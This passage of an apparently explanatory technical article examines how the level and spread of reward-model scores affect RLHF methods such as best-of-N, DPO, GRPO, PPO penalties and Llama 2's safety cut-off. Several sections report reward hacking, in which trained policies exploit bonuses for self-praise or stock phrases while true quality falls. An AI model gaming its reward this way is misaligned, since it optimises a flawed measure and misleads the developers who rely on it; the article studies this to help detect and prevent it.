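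Best-of-N ignores offsets, so those disagreements were not nominal. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that repeated training runs of one configuration ordered 15 to 19 percent of same-prompt pairs differently. Retraining is thus like a year in which both the general price level and many relative prices change, and subtracting the offset corrects only for the change in the general level. Munos and colleagues note that in repeated rounds of training, each reward model also diverges from the last because the policy's new responses change the distribution of the reward model's training data.

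### Rewards that depend on the response alone

A change in the gaps between scores can raise scores across all prompts and look like inflation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits a reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that depends on the prompt and response together. A reward model's preference for long answers, for example, belongs mostly to the response-only part.

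The method splits the score gap between two responses into a response-only gap and a prompt-related gap. It calculates the score gap for the same pair under many different prompts, then searches for a single number to subtract from all of these gaps so that the predicted preferences average 50%. That number is the response-only gap, and the remainder under each prompt is the prompt-related gap. If the score gaps under three equally likely prompts are 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, the response-only gap is 2.0, and the prompt-related gaps are −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

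A prompt offset belongs to neither part, since it cancels before the calculation begins. The response-only part does not cancel, because two responses to the same prompt can differ in it. If retraining makes a reward model give more weight to length, and the policy writes longer responses than those in the reference set, the policy's average score rises on every prompt. A developer could easily mistake this for a general rise in the level. Comparing the policy's scores with those of the reference responses would reveal that the gaps between them have widened.

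The response-only part of a score gap can be large. When Mao and colleagues replaced the prompts in two training datasets with randomly chosen ones, a strong open reward model still produced score gaps centred near their original values. The model had apparently learned to tell good responses from bad ones largely without regard to the question. Mao and colleagues then trained new reward models, giving priority to comparisons with a small response-only gap. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 72 to 82 percent for one 8-billion-parameter model and from 66 to 75 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one.

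### How much levels vary in practice

In practice, a reward model's average score varies widely from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the scores of six reward models, even though the average human rating hardly varied across those prompts. Three of the six models were trained on ratings of single responses, so pairwise training cannot be the only cause.

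The levels also carried some information. On another dataset, where human ratings did vary between prompts, each prompt's average score correlated with its average rating at 0.40 to 0.58. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the reference means on this dataset and selected responses from the whole pool, the average rating of the selected set fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It fell most for two reward models trained on pairwise comparisons, whose loss does nothing to make their levels informative. One possible reason is that the features that make one response better than another also vary between prompts, so a network that has learned to recognise good responses also partly recognises prompts with good responses.

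There is less evidence about how score levels change over time. No published experiment appears to have scored one fixed set of responses with successive versions of a pairwise reward model and reported the change in offsets. Wolf and colleagues trained suitable reward models in their four rounds, but they rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before comparing distributions. This rescaling suits their purpose because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it also removes each model's score level.

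The closest thing to a direct measurement is *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran six existing video reward models on the same videos and converted the scores to a range of 1 to 5. Scores from one version of VideoScore clustered near the bottom, while its successor scored many videos near the top. A threshold of 3 would have had very different effects in the two versions. However, the successor has a different design and reasons in words before scoring, so the comparison shows how scores can change when one product replaces another but provides little evidence about routine retraining.

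### A level that improved without absolute training

Tang and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that a score's absolute level can become more accurate when the training signal is purely relative. Their reward model, RewardVerse, writes criteria for each prompt and scores a video on each one. One training term rewarded scoring the better video of a pair higher, and another rewarded matching the difference between the two human ratings. Adding a constant to both of the model's scores would change neither term.

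Before training, the scores on 240 test videos averaged 0.610 points above the human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. Afterwards, they averaged 0.164 points above. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.24 to 0.51, and the standard deviation of the scores from 0.46 to 1.33.

RewardVerse's design helps explain the lower bias. Each score is an average of the numbers 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the underlying language model assigns to each digit. Scores can't leave this range, and the digits already have some meaning for the language model from its earlier training. The average score before training was about 4.3, which left room to rise by 0.7 points or fall by 3.3. Training that widened the gaps between scores was therefore likely to lower the average, towards the human average of about 3.65.

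A reward model with an unbounded output has no such limits, but the RewardVerse result is still evidence that the part of a score the loss does not determine need not be noise. The level of RewardVerse's scores came from its output format and its language model, and relative training happened to improve it. The absolute size of the bias shrank on only 10 of the 16 aspects of video quality tested.

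### Training the policy against a frozen reward model

If the developer freezes the reward model and trains only the policy, the offsets cannot change. If the prompts also stay the same, the prompt-mix term is zero, and any rise in the average score comes from larger gaps. Such a rise is not inflation, but the reward model may score some kinds of response too highly, and training makes the policy write more of them.

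Researchers call the result over-optimisation or reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues summarise an early demonstration by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who simulated a "true" reward and trained a second reward model to imitate it. As the policy trained further against the imitation, its true reward began to fall.

Wolf and colleagues repeated this kind of simulation over several rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human judges, and much smaller reward models, most with 70 million parameters, learned from its choices. The researchers measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every response the same probability and grows as those probabilities move apart. In the first round, the large model's score for the policy collapsed once the divergence passed about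 200, and ended below zero. The collapse matters more than the final score being negative, because the position of zero depends on where the large model's scores are centred.

Retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses reduced over-optimisation. After four rounds, the large model's scores stayed positive even at high divergence, and the small reward model's scores were closer to them. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained under every method Wolf and colleagues tried.

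Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a case in which they knew exactly how much the scores were inflated. One language model scored each response against written criteria, and a second added 0.5 if the response had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. If the share of self-praising responses rises from 10 to 70 percent, the average training score rises by 0.3 without any change in quality.

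In six of eight experiments, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. The training score then kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. Policies trained on medical questions started at 42.8 on a health benchmark. Training without a bonus raised this to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In the instruction-following experiments, policies began to exploit a bonus for particular words around step 116 and a bonus for self-praise around step 478. Policies tended to exploit a feature sooner if it often accompanied good responses early in training. An early rise in score can therefore come partly from real improvement and partly from the policy starting to exploit the bonus.

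A reward model is least reliable on responses unlike those in its training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that accuracy can fall when the subject, difficulty or format changes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model whose internal representations of hacked responses formed a cluster far from its representations of the policy's responses before training. A reward model is extrapolating when it scores responses in such a cluster, even though its scale has not changed.

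The score gaps between the policy's own responses can also shrink as its average score rises. *MetaRM* (2024) reports that, across 1,000 prompts with two sampled responses each, the differences in score became less varied during training. It attributes this to the reward model losing the ability to tell the new responses apart. The gaps may also have shrunk partly because the policy began to write more similar responses.

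New human comparisons can show whether a rise in score reflects better responses. If a policy's new responses score 1 point higher than its old ones on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that judges will prefer the new ones 73 percent of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports an early test of this kind. The policies improved considerably in head-to-head votes by crowdworkers, but the size of the improvement did not match the reward models' predictions.

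### Direct preference optimisation

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, developers train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The scores they watch come from the policy's own probabilities.

The method starts from a standard goal in policy training, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. The constant β sets the cost of moving away. For a reward r, the best policy is

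π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of every score gap. DPO therefore leaves it out and treats β log(π/π₀) as the implied reward of a response. This reward is positive if the response has become more probable since the start, negative if it has become less probable, and zero if its probability is the same. Training adjusts the policy to widen the gap between the implied rewards of preferred and rejected responses.

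The gap can widen while both implied rewards fall. The table gives an example with β = 1.

| | Starting probability | New probability | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.41 |
| Rejected response | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.71 |
| All other responses together | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The implied rewards of the preferred and rejected responses both started at zero and now differ by 2.30. The predicted odds that a judge favors the preferred response have therefore risen from even to 10 to 1, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.10. Judged by the loss, training has succeeded, although the policy is now less likely to write the preferred response than it was at the start.

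Training can make both the preferred and rejected responses less probable because their probabilities depend on the same parameters. Suppose the two responses share much of their wording, and raising a certain parameter would increase the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 and of the rejected response by 2. Lowering the parameter by the same amount widens the gap by 1, so training lowers it, and both responses become less probable.

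Implied rewards cannot all fall by the same amount, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must add up to 1. Lowering every implied reward by 0.41 would multiply every probability by two-thirds and leave a third of the total unaccounted for. A fall shared by the preferred and rejected responses is therefore a real change, whereas in ordinary reward-model scores it might be nominal. When both responses lose probability, other responses must gain it. Here they gain 0.38, with 0.10 coming from the preferred response and 0.28 from the rejected one. Similarly, a household with a fixed budget that spends less on both bread and haircuts must spend or save more elsewhere.

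The average implied reward also depends on which policy produced the responses. Over responses drawn from the starting policy, it equals −β times the KL divergence of the starting policy from the new one (the reverse of the divergence in the training goal), so it can never be positive. It is −0.67 in the example. The average over responses drawn from the new policy is 0.39, and it can never be negative. The responses in a DPO dataset often come from the starting policy or one like it, so when their average reward falls, it is partly because the policy has changed at all.

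The effect of this shift on quality depends on which responses gained probability. The policy may now write something better if the preferred and rejected responses were both mediocre, but it has become worse at that prompt if the preferred response was correct and most of the alternatives are wrong. The implied rewards of the original pair are consistent with either outcome, so the developer has to sample new responses from the policy and judge them.

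## Which training and selection methods ignore the level of scores

A change in the level of a reward model's scores does harm only if it changes the result of the method that uses them. A developer can test a method by adding the same amount c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x and seeing whether the result changes. The result stays the same for best-of-N, for reward maximisation with a KL penalty, and for training algorithms that compare each response with others to the same prompt. The level matters when a method combines the scores with a number set separately, such as a fixed score of −1 for every response that is cut off at the length limit.

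### Best-of-N

Best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, so adding c(x) to their scores never changes its choice. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used best-of-16 to test four reward models with the same 13-billion-parameter policy. The policy solved 46 percent of school mathematics problems without selection and between 60.5 and 67.5 percent with it, depending on the reward model. Differences in score level between the four reward models would not affect this comparison.

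The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter for best-of-N either, because it uses only their order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-N.

### Reward maximisation with a KL penalty

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Adding c(x) to the score changes this weight to

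π₀(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) + c(x))/β) = exp(c(x)/β) × π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Adding c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x multiplies all their weights by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β). Dividing the weights by their sum to get probabilities cancels this factor, so the best policy stays the same, as Rafailov and colleagues prove.

Suppose the starting policy writes two responses equally often and β is 1. If their scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 3.69 and 1.36, so the best policy writes the first response 73 percent of the time. If the scores are 5 and 4 instead, the weights are 74.2 and 27.3, and the first response's share is still 73 percent.

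The maximum itself rises by the average of c(x), since every policy earns the same extra amount. This matters to any method that uses the maximum as a number. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such method, value-incentivised preference optimisation, which adds the best achievable value to the reward model's loss to account for uncertainty about the scores. Without a further restriction, training could improve that term indefinitely by shifting all the scores. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by measuring how much a policy improves on a fixed calibration policy, which cancels c(x) because both policies earn it.

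### Baselines and group means

In practice, developers approach the best policy through many small updates. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, each update makes every sampled response more probable in proportion to its score. Adding c(x) to the scores does not change the average update. It pushes up every response by the same amount, weighted by how often the policy generates it, and these pushes cancel out because probabilities must sum to 1.

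However, a single update uses only a few responses, so the pushes don't cancel exactly. If scores of 3 and 1 become 103 and 101, both responses get a large push just because the policy happened to write them. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) notes that such a shift preserves the ranking but changes the variance of the updates, which can make training unstable.

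The usual way to remove the level of scores is to subtract a baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts their mean score. Four responses that score 1.2, 3.4, 0.7 and 2.9 have a mean of 2.05, so the update uses −0.85, 1.35, −1.35 and 0.85. Adding 100 to all four scores would not change these numbers. The original version of GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, here 1.13, which gives −0.75, 1.20, −1.20 and 0.75. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) apply this version to image generators, and value it because prompts can have rewards on very different scales.

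In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the baseline comes from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the final reward from the prompt and the part of the response written so far. Subtracting this prediction removes c(x) only to the extent that the value model has learned it. If a developer switches to a retrained reward model that scores everything 5 points higher, the old value model's predictions will be about 5 points too low, and almost every response will look better than expected until the value model learns the new level. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* starts the value model as a copy of the reward model, so its predictions begin at roughly the right level.

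Many PPO implementations also subtract the average score over a batch of prompts. This removes a shift common to all prompts, but not the differences between their offsets. Suppose a batch has two responses, one that scores 3.2 on a prompt with an offset of 3.0 and one that scores 1.0 on a prompt with an offset of 0.5. Subtracting the batch mean of 2.1 leaves 1.1 and −1.1, even though the second response is further above its prompt's offset (by 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the first). These errors mostly average out over many batches, so they slow training more than they misdirect it.

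### Penalties for unfinished responses

Developers usually limit the length of responses during training. A response that reaches the limit stops without the special token that marks the end of a text, and many reward models learn to give a meaningful score only at that token. In an example from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), a reward model's output is 0.65 at the end token and mostly between −2 and −7 before it. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, therefore gave every unfinished summary a score of −1. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* uses a score of −10 for unfinished responses.

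The effect of a fixed score depends on the average score of finished responses. A score of −1 is a 4-point penalty if that average is +3 and a 4-point bonus if it is −5. The table shows a group of four responses before and after the reward model's scores shift by −8.

| | Score | Minus group mean | Shifted score | Minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, best | 4 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Finished, middle | 3 | 1 | −5 | −1 |
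| Finished, worst | 2 | 0 | −6 | −2 |
| Unfinished | −1 | −3 | −1 | 3 |

The gaps between the finished responses are the same in both cases. Yet GRPO would train the policy to finish its answers in the first case and to keep writing in the second. Subtracting the group mean doesn't help, because the shift applies to only three of the four scores. A developer could avoid the problem by setting the penalty relative to the finished responses, for example 4 points below their mean score.

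The level of a reward model's scores can vary enough between training runs to matter. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes, each with four random seeds. The mean score on the validation data was 2.1 for the smallest size, 0.9 for the middle one and 4.8 for the largest. For the middle size, the mean had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between seeds, compared with about 1.4 for the scores from a single model. A middle-sized model whose mean was one standard deviation below the average across seeds would have had a mean of about −1.5, so a score of −1 from that model would have been slightly better than typical.

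Scores that are acceptable on average can also cause problems for particular prompts. For one Reddit post, the largest reward model gave the human-written summary −1.7 and a finished summary from the policy before reinforcement learning −3.4. An unfinished summary, with its fixed penalty score of −1, would have scored higher than both. The penalty still worked overall, since the policies that Huang and colleagues trained learned to end their summaries.

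A score of −10 is less likely to become a bonus, but it can obscure differences in quality. If the unfinished response in the first case scored −10, the group's standard deviation would rise from 1.9 to 5.7. After division by the standard deviation, the gap between the best and worst finished responses would shrink from 1.07 to 0.35. *DLER* (2025), which uses a length limit to make responses shorter, reports a related problem in which tightening the limit from 16,000 to 4,000 tokens raised the average variance of rewards within a prompt from 0.29 to 0.40, and accuracy fell under GRPO. Normalising over the whole batch instead stabilised training and restored accuracy.

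### Clipping, sums and products

Clipping replaces scores beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself. With an upper limit of 5, scores of 3.4 and 2.9 stay as they are, but if both rise by 3, to 6.4 and 5.9, clipping turns them both into 5 and the gap disappears. Squashing scores with a logistic function has a similar but milder effect. The gap between 0 and 1 becomes 0.23, while the equal gap between 4 and 5 becomes 0.01. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) combines clipping with normalisation. Subtracting a mean first protects against a shift in all the scores, but scores for prompts with unusually high or low offsets can still hit the limits.

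Dividing scores by their average absolute size also makes the level matter. Scores of 1 and 2 have an average size of 1.5, so division shrinks the gap between them from 1 to 0.67. The same gap between 101 and 102 shrinks to 0.01. In *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in simulated control tasks, where a common method divides by the average size of predicted returns. They divided by the average size of the differences from a baseline instead, and the average success rate with the best single setting rose from 29.5 to 49.3 percent.

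Adding another reward to the score does not make the score's level matter. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, subtract 0.5 from a response's score for each listed fault, such as a stock phrase that the policy has begun to overuse. By the end of training without penalties, scores averaged about 1 in their counselling task and 12 in their creative-writing task. One fault lowers a response's score by 0.5 in either task, and whether that is a large penalty depends on the usual size of the gaps between responses' scores.

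The level does matter if the developer adds the reward model's score to only some responses. Suppose a correct answer to a mathematics problem receives a reward of 1 plus its reward-model score, while a wrong answer receives 0. A correct answer that scores 0.5 receives 1.5, but if all the scores fall by 3, it receives −1.5, which is less than a wrong answer receives. The level also matters if the developer multiplies scores by another quantity. For example, doubling the score of a polite response raises its reward if the score is positive but lowers it if the score is negative.

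### Scores that accumulate over a response

So far each response has received one score, whatever its length. If a policy collects a score at every step and can end the episode, adding a constant to each score changes how long it should continue. Adding 1 point per step gives a ten-step episode 10 extra points and a two-step episode only 2. Subtracting 1 point per step favours stopping early. Park and colleagues therefore claim only that a constant shift is harmless in tasks without an end.

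This can arise in language models when a reward model scores parts of a response separately. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) scores short segments of text, so adding 1 point to every segment's score would benefit longer responses more. The method centres the scores using normalisers that depend on a segment's position in the response, partly because opening segments are often greetings, which tend to score low.

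If the algorithm discounts later rewards, a single score at the end can also favour shorter or longer responses, depending on its sign. With a discount of 1 percent per token, a score of 3 is worth 1.8 after 50 tokens and 1.1 after 100, which favours the shorter response. A score of −5 is worth −3.0 after 50 tokens and −1.8 after 100, which favours the longer one. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and Huang and colleagues avoid this by not discounting.

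A less obvious case is reward whitening, an optional step that Huang and colleagues describe. In PPO, each token has its own reward, usually a small KL penalty, with the reward model's score added at the last token. Whitening subtracts the mean m of these rewards, divides by their standard deviation s and, in the version used here, adds m back. A reward v becomes v/s + m(1 − 1/s). The second term is the same for every token, so longer responses accumulate more of it. If m is 0.1 and s is 0.5, the term is −0.1 per token, so 20 extra tokens lower the total by 2 points. If the scores were low enough to make m negative, the term would instead raise the total with each extra token. Huang and colleagues found that whitening made summaries shorter, and this term may be part of the reason.

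### Normalisation before reinforcement learning

Early systems normalised the reward model before training the policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) adjusted the scores so that responses from the starting policy had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In some experiments, the reward model was retrained 19 times while the policy was learning, each time with a new random output layer, so each version could have had a different level and scale. Because the starting policy stayed the same, its responses could be used to compare the versions, like the fixed basket of goods in a price index. The stated purpose was to keep the scale consistent, which matters because the KL penalty is also in score units.

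In the 2020 summarisation project that Huang and colleagues reproduced, OpenAI researchers shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Huang and colleagues did this by subtracting the mean score of the reference summaries in the training data from the constant in the reward model's output layer. For InstructGPT, a 2022 system that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that answers written by its labellers averaged 0. This makes fixed penalties easier to interpret, since a score of −1 is one point below the average reference answer. Rafailov and colleagues mention reducing variance as another reason for centring.

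Later implementations differ in whether they normalise the reward model's scores. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares five and finds that three do, while all five normalise the differences from the baseline within each batch. Its own implementation leaves the scores as they are, and its results were robust even though the reward models had very different output ranges. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a widely used software framework, normalises both the scores and the differences. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, most open-source PPO implementations standardise scores.

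GRPO and similar algorithms no longer need a separate centring step, because subtracting the group mean removes each prompt's offset at every update. Baldo and colleagues subtract the group mean from raw Bradley-Terry scores and do not divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean does not protect against over-optimisation, which changes the gaps between scores. Without penalties, their creative-writing policy reached an average score of 12.2 late in training, but almost all its stories contained the word "galactic". With penalties, the average score was 10.9, but the final policy scored 60.5 on a separate writing benchmark, compared with 54.8 without them.

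### Scale and reward variance

Multiplying every score by a constant has a different effect from adding a constant to every score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying the scores by a factor at a fixed β is equivalent to dividing β by that factor. In the example with scores of 2 and 1, doubling the scores raises the first response's share under the best policy from 73 to 88 percent.

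| Use of the scores | Add c(x) to every score | Double every score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Same response | Same response |
| Best policy with a fixed KL penalty | Same policy | Further from the starting policy |
| Subtract the group mean | Same update | Twice the push |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | Same update | Same update |
| Subtract 0.5 for each fault | Same relative penalty | Penalty counts half as much |
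| Fixed score for unfinished responses | Penalty changes | Penalty changes |

Even when two reward models have the same overall scale, one may give nearly equal scores to the responses that a policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of these scores with reward variance, the variance of the scores over a policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled responses, so it doesn't depend on the level of the scores, but doubling every score quadruples it. Accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, doesn't depend on the size of the gaps.

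Suppose three equally common responses are, from best to worst, A, B and C. One reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0, which is the correct order. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, which reverses B and C. After subtracting the mean, the first gives A a push of 0.01 and the second a push of 0.5, so the policy initially learns to write A much faster with the less accurate model. Multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would solve this problem. The problem would be harder to solve if the first model also gave a score of 10 to some response that the policy almost never writes, because the model's overall scale would then look normal.

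Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows training however accurate the reward model is. When the variance is low, the training objective is nearly flat at the starting policy and for some distance around it. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows in proportion to the average variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times longer. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost completely inaccurate one.

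To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models normalised to the same scale. A strong existing reward model supplied the "true" reward. Five reward models were trained on its preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other sources. A sixth ranked responses as the true reward did, but with smaller gaps between scores. On the policy's own responses, the five trained models were 59 to 66 percent accurate, with variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The sixth was 100 percent accurate, with a variance of 0.11.

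The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one learned model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. Accuracy mattered more with longer training, when the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

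High variance does not guarantee a high true reward either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one that scored lowest on a standard accuracy benchmark had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training with it raised its own scores the most but did not produce the highest true reward. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, because the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

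## Fixed score thresholds in use

Fixed thresholds depend on the level of the scores, but developers use them, and some have worked well. The best evidence for them comes from Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023.

### Llama 2's safety cut-off

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, using more than a million human comparisons. It converted each raw score into a number between 0 and 1 with a logistic function and treated a response as unsafe if its safety score was below 0.15.

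During PPO training, the cut-off helped determine which reward model supplied the reward. If the developers had tagged a prompt as likely to draw out unsafe answers, or if the response scored below 0.15 for safety, the policy received the safety score. Otherwise it received the helpfulness score. One answer in the paper explains how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up, and it scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. If its prompt were untagged, this answer would receive a reward of 0.98 before normalisation, because its safety score is above the cut-off.

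On a labelled test set, 89 percent of the responses scoring below the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), and 55 percent of all unsafe responses scored below it (a recall of 0.55). A score below 0.15 was therefore good evidence that a response was unsafe, but since the cut-off missed 45 percent of unsafe responses, a score above it was much weaker evidence that a response was safe.

Touvron and colleagues also checked whether the scores agreed with absolute judgements of quality. They had three annotators rate each answer in a test set from 1 to 7 and found the reward models "well calibrated" with the ratings. They concluded that a score can serve as a "point-wise metric", a measure of one response on its own, even though they had trained the models on pairs of responses.

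A figure in the appendix plots average scores against human ratings, separately for helpfulness and safety, with shading for one standard deviation above and below the average. A threshold, however, applies to individual responses. Suppose that responses rated 6 score 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half, while responses rated 3 score 0.6 and 0.2 on the same halves. The better responses score higher on average, at 0.7 compared with 0.4, but a threshold of 0.55 would accept the poor responses on the first half of the prompts and reject the good ones on the second half. The shading would show a standard deviation of 0.2 at both ratings, but not whether it came from prompt offsets or from errors on individual responses.

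The calibration result is still evidence that pairwise scores have some absolute meaning. Annotators also labelled responses as safe or unsafe, and an extra term in the safety model's loss used those labels, which partly explains the result for that model. The helpfulness model is the better test because its loss had no such term.

Both models also used a margin in the loss, which pushed the scores of two responses further apart when annotators strongly preferred one. With a large margin, the scores tended to split into two groups. A cut-off between two groups is less fragile than one in the middle of a single cluster, because a small shift in scores moves few responses across it.

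### The effect of a shift on the cut-off

Meta collected new comparisons every week, trained successive reward models on them and produced five versions of the policy. A cut-off chosen for one reward model may not suit the next. For example, a response that scores 0.15 after the logistic function has a raw score of −1.73. If a new reward model adds 0.5 to every raw score, the same response scores 0.23 (a raw score of −1.23) and passes a cut-off of 0.15.

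| Response | Old raw score | Old score | New raw score | New score | Change at a cut-off of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.50 | 0.08 | −2.00 | 0.12 | None, still below |
| B | −2.00 | 0.12 | −1.50 | 0.18 | Now passes |
| Ponzi scheme answer | −1.32 | 0.21 | −0.82 | 0.30 | None, still above |

After this shift, the cut-off would miss every response that used to score between 0.10 and 0.15. A shift of 0.5 in the other direction would lower the Ponzi answer's safety score to 0.14. On an untagged prompt, its reward would then drop from 0.98 to 0.14, even though no judge had changed their mind about it.

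The usual test of pairwise accuracy would not detect either shift, but remeasuring precision and recall would. For the upward shift, a cut-off of 0.23 would restore the old decisions.

Much of Meta's procedure avoided this risk because it compared scores with each other instead of with a fixed cut-off. Up to the fourth version of the policy, the developers relied on sampling several answers to each prompt and training on the one with the highest score. They also generated safer answers by adding a safety instruction to some prompts, and kept such an answer only if it scored higher than the original answer.

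### Stopping at a good enough response

Thresholds could also save computing time. Best-of-N always generates N responses, even if the first is excellent. A system could instead generate responses one at a time and stop when one scores above, say, 3.

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, consider a fixed threshold inadequate for deciding when to stop generating responses, because typical scores vary by prompt. They generated 960 responses to each of 100 prompts and found large differences in the median score, even with the same reward model. If the median is 5 for one prompt and −2 for another, the first response to the higher-scoring prompt will usually meet a threshold of 3, while responses to the other may never meet it.

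Their method sets a separate standard for each prompt. The benchmark κ is the 99th percentile of the scores that the policy's responses to the prompt would receive, which is roughly the score of the best response in a hundred. A response with score v then has an "acceptance rate" of

min(2 × exp(v) / (exp(v) + exp(κ)), 1)

The fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge prefers this response to one at the benchmark. It equals one half when v = κ, so doubling it gives a response at the benchmark an acceptance rate of 1. If κ is 4, a response scoring 3 has an acceptance rate of 0.54 and one scoring 3.5 has 0.76. Adding 10 to every score for the prompt would raise κ to 14 and leave these rates unchanged.

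The system has to estimate the benchmark as it goes. After a minimum number of responses, it takes exp(score) for each one and fits an exponential distribution to the values above the median. It uses the fit to estimate κ and how much the next response is likely to improve on the best so far. A prompt offset multiplies all the exp(score) values by the same factor, which rescales the fitted distribution but cancels out of the acceptance rate.

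The system stops when the expected improvement from another response is less than the cost of generating it. Suppose an accepted response is worth 1, each new response costs 0.01, and the next one has a 5 percent chance of reaching the benchmark. If the best response so far has an acceptance rate of 0.6, that chance alone is worth 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, so the system continues. If the best rate is 0.9, the same chance is worth only 0.005, so the system stops unless possible smaller improvements make up the difference. The actual algorithm deliberately overestimates the possible improvement, especially when it has seen few responses, to avoid stopping too early.

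A simpler version stops when the best acceptance rate reaches a target such as 0.9. This target is also a fixed threshold, but the acceptance rate no longer includes the prompt offset.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. For targets of 0.75 or higher, the simpler version matched the acceptance rate of best-of-N with 15 to 35 percent fewer responses, with the largest reductions at the strictest targets. In a separate test where the full algorithm and best-of-N generated the same number of responses on average, the full algorithm's best response had the higher score in more than 54 percent of comparisons at most cost settings, counting ties as half.

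These experiments compare the method only with best-of-N, so they don't measure how badly a fixed threshold would have done. They also measure success by the reward model's own scores. A percentile benchmark falls when the policy is bad at a prompt, so if every answer to a medical question contains the same dangerous error, the system will still accept one of them. A threshold with a reliable absolute meaning would reject them all.

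### Arbitrary offsets or real differences

Median scores may differ between prompts because the reward model gives them arbitrary offsets, or because the policy answers some prompts better than others. A median of 5 for "What is the capital of Peru?" and −2 for a difficult proof would fit either explanation. If the policy does answer the first prompt better, the two prompts should fare differently under a fixed threshold. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, so a developer needs another measure of quality, such as human ratings.

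Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's data allow such a comparison for other reward models. On the HelpSteer dataset, keeping the 30 percent of responses with the highest raw scores across all prompts gave an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. Random selection would have given 2.83, and perfect selection 3.73. Using the same cut-off for every prompt therefore worked fairly well within this single dataset.

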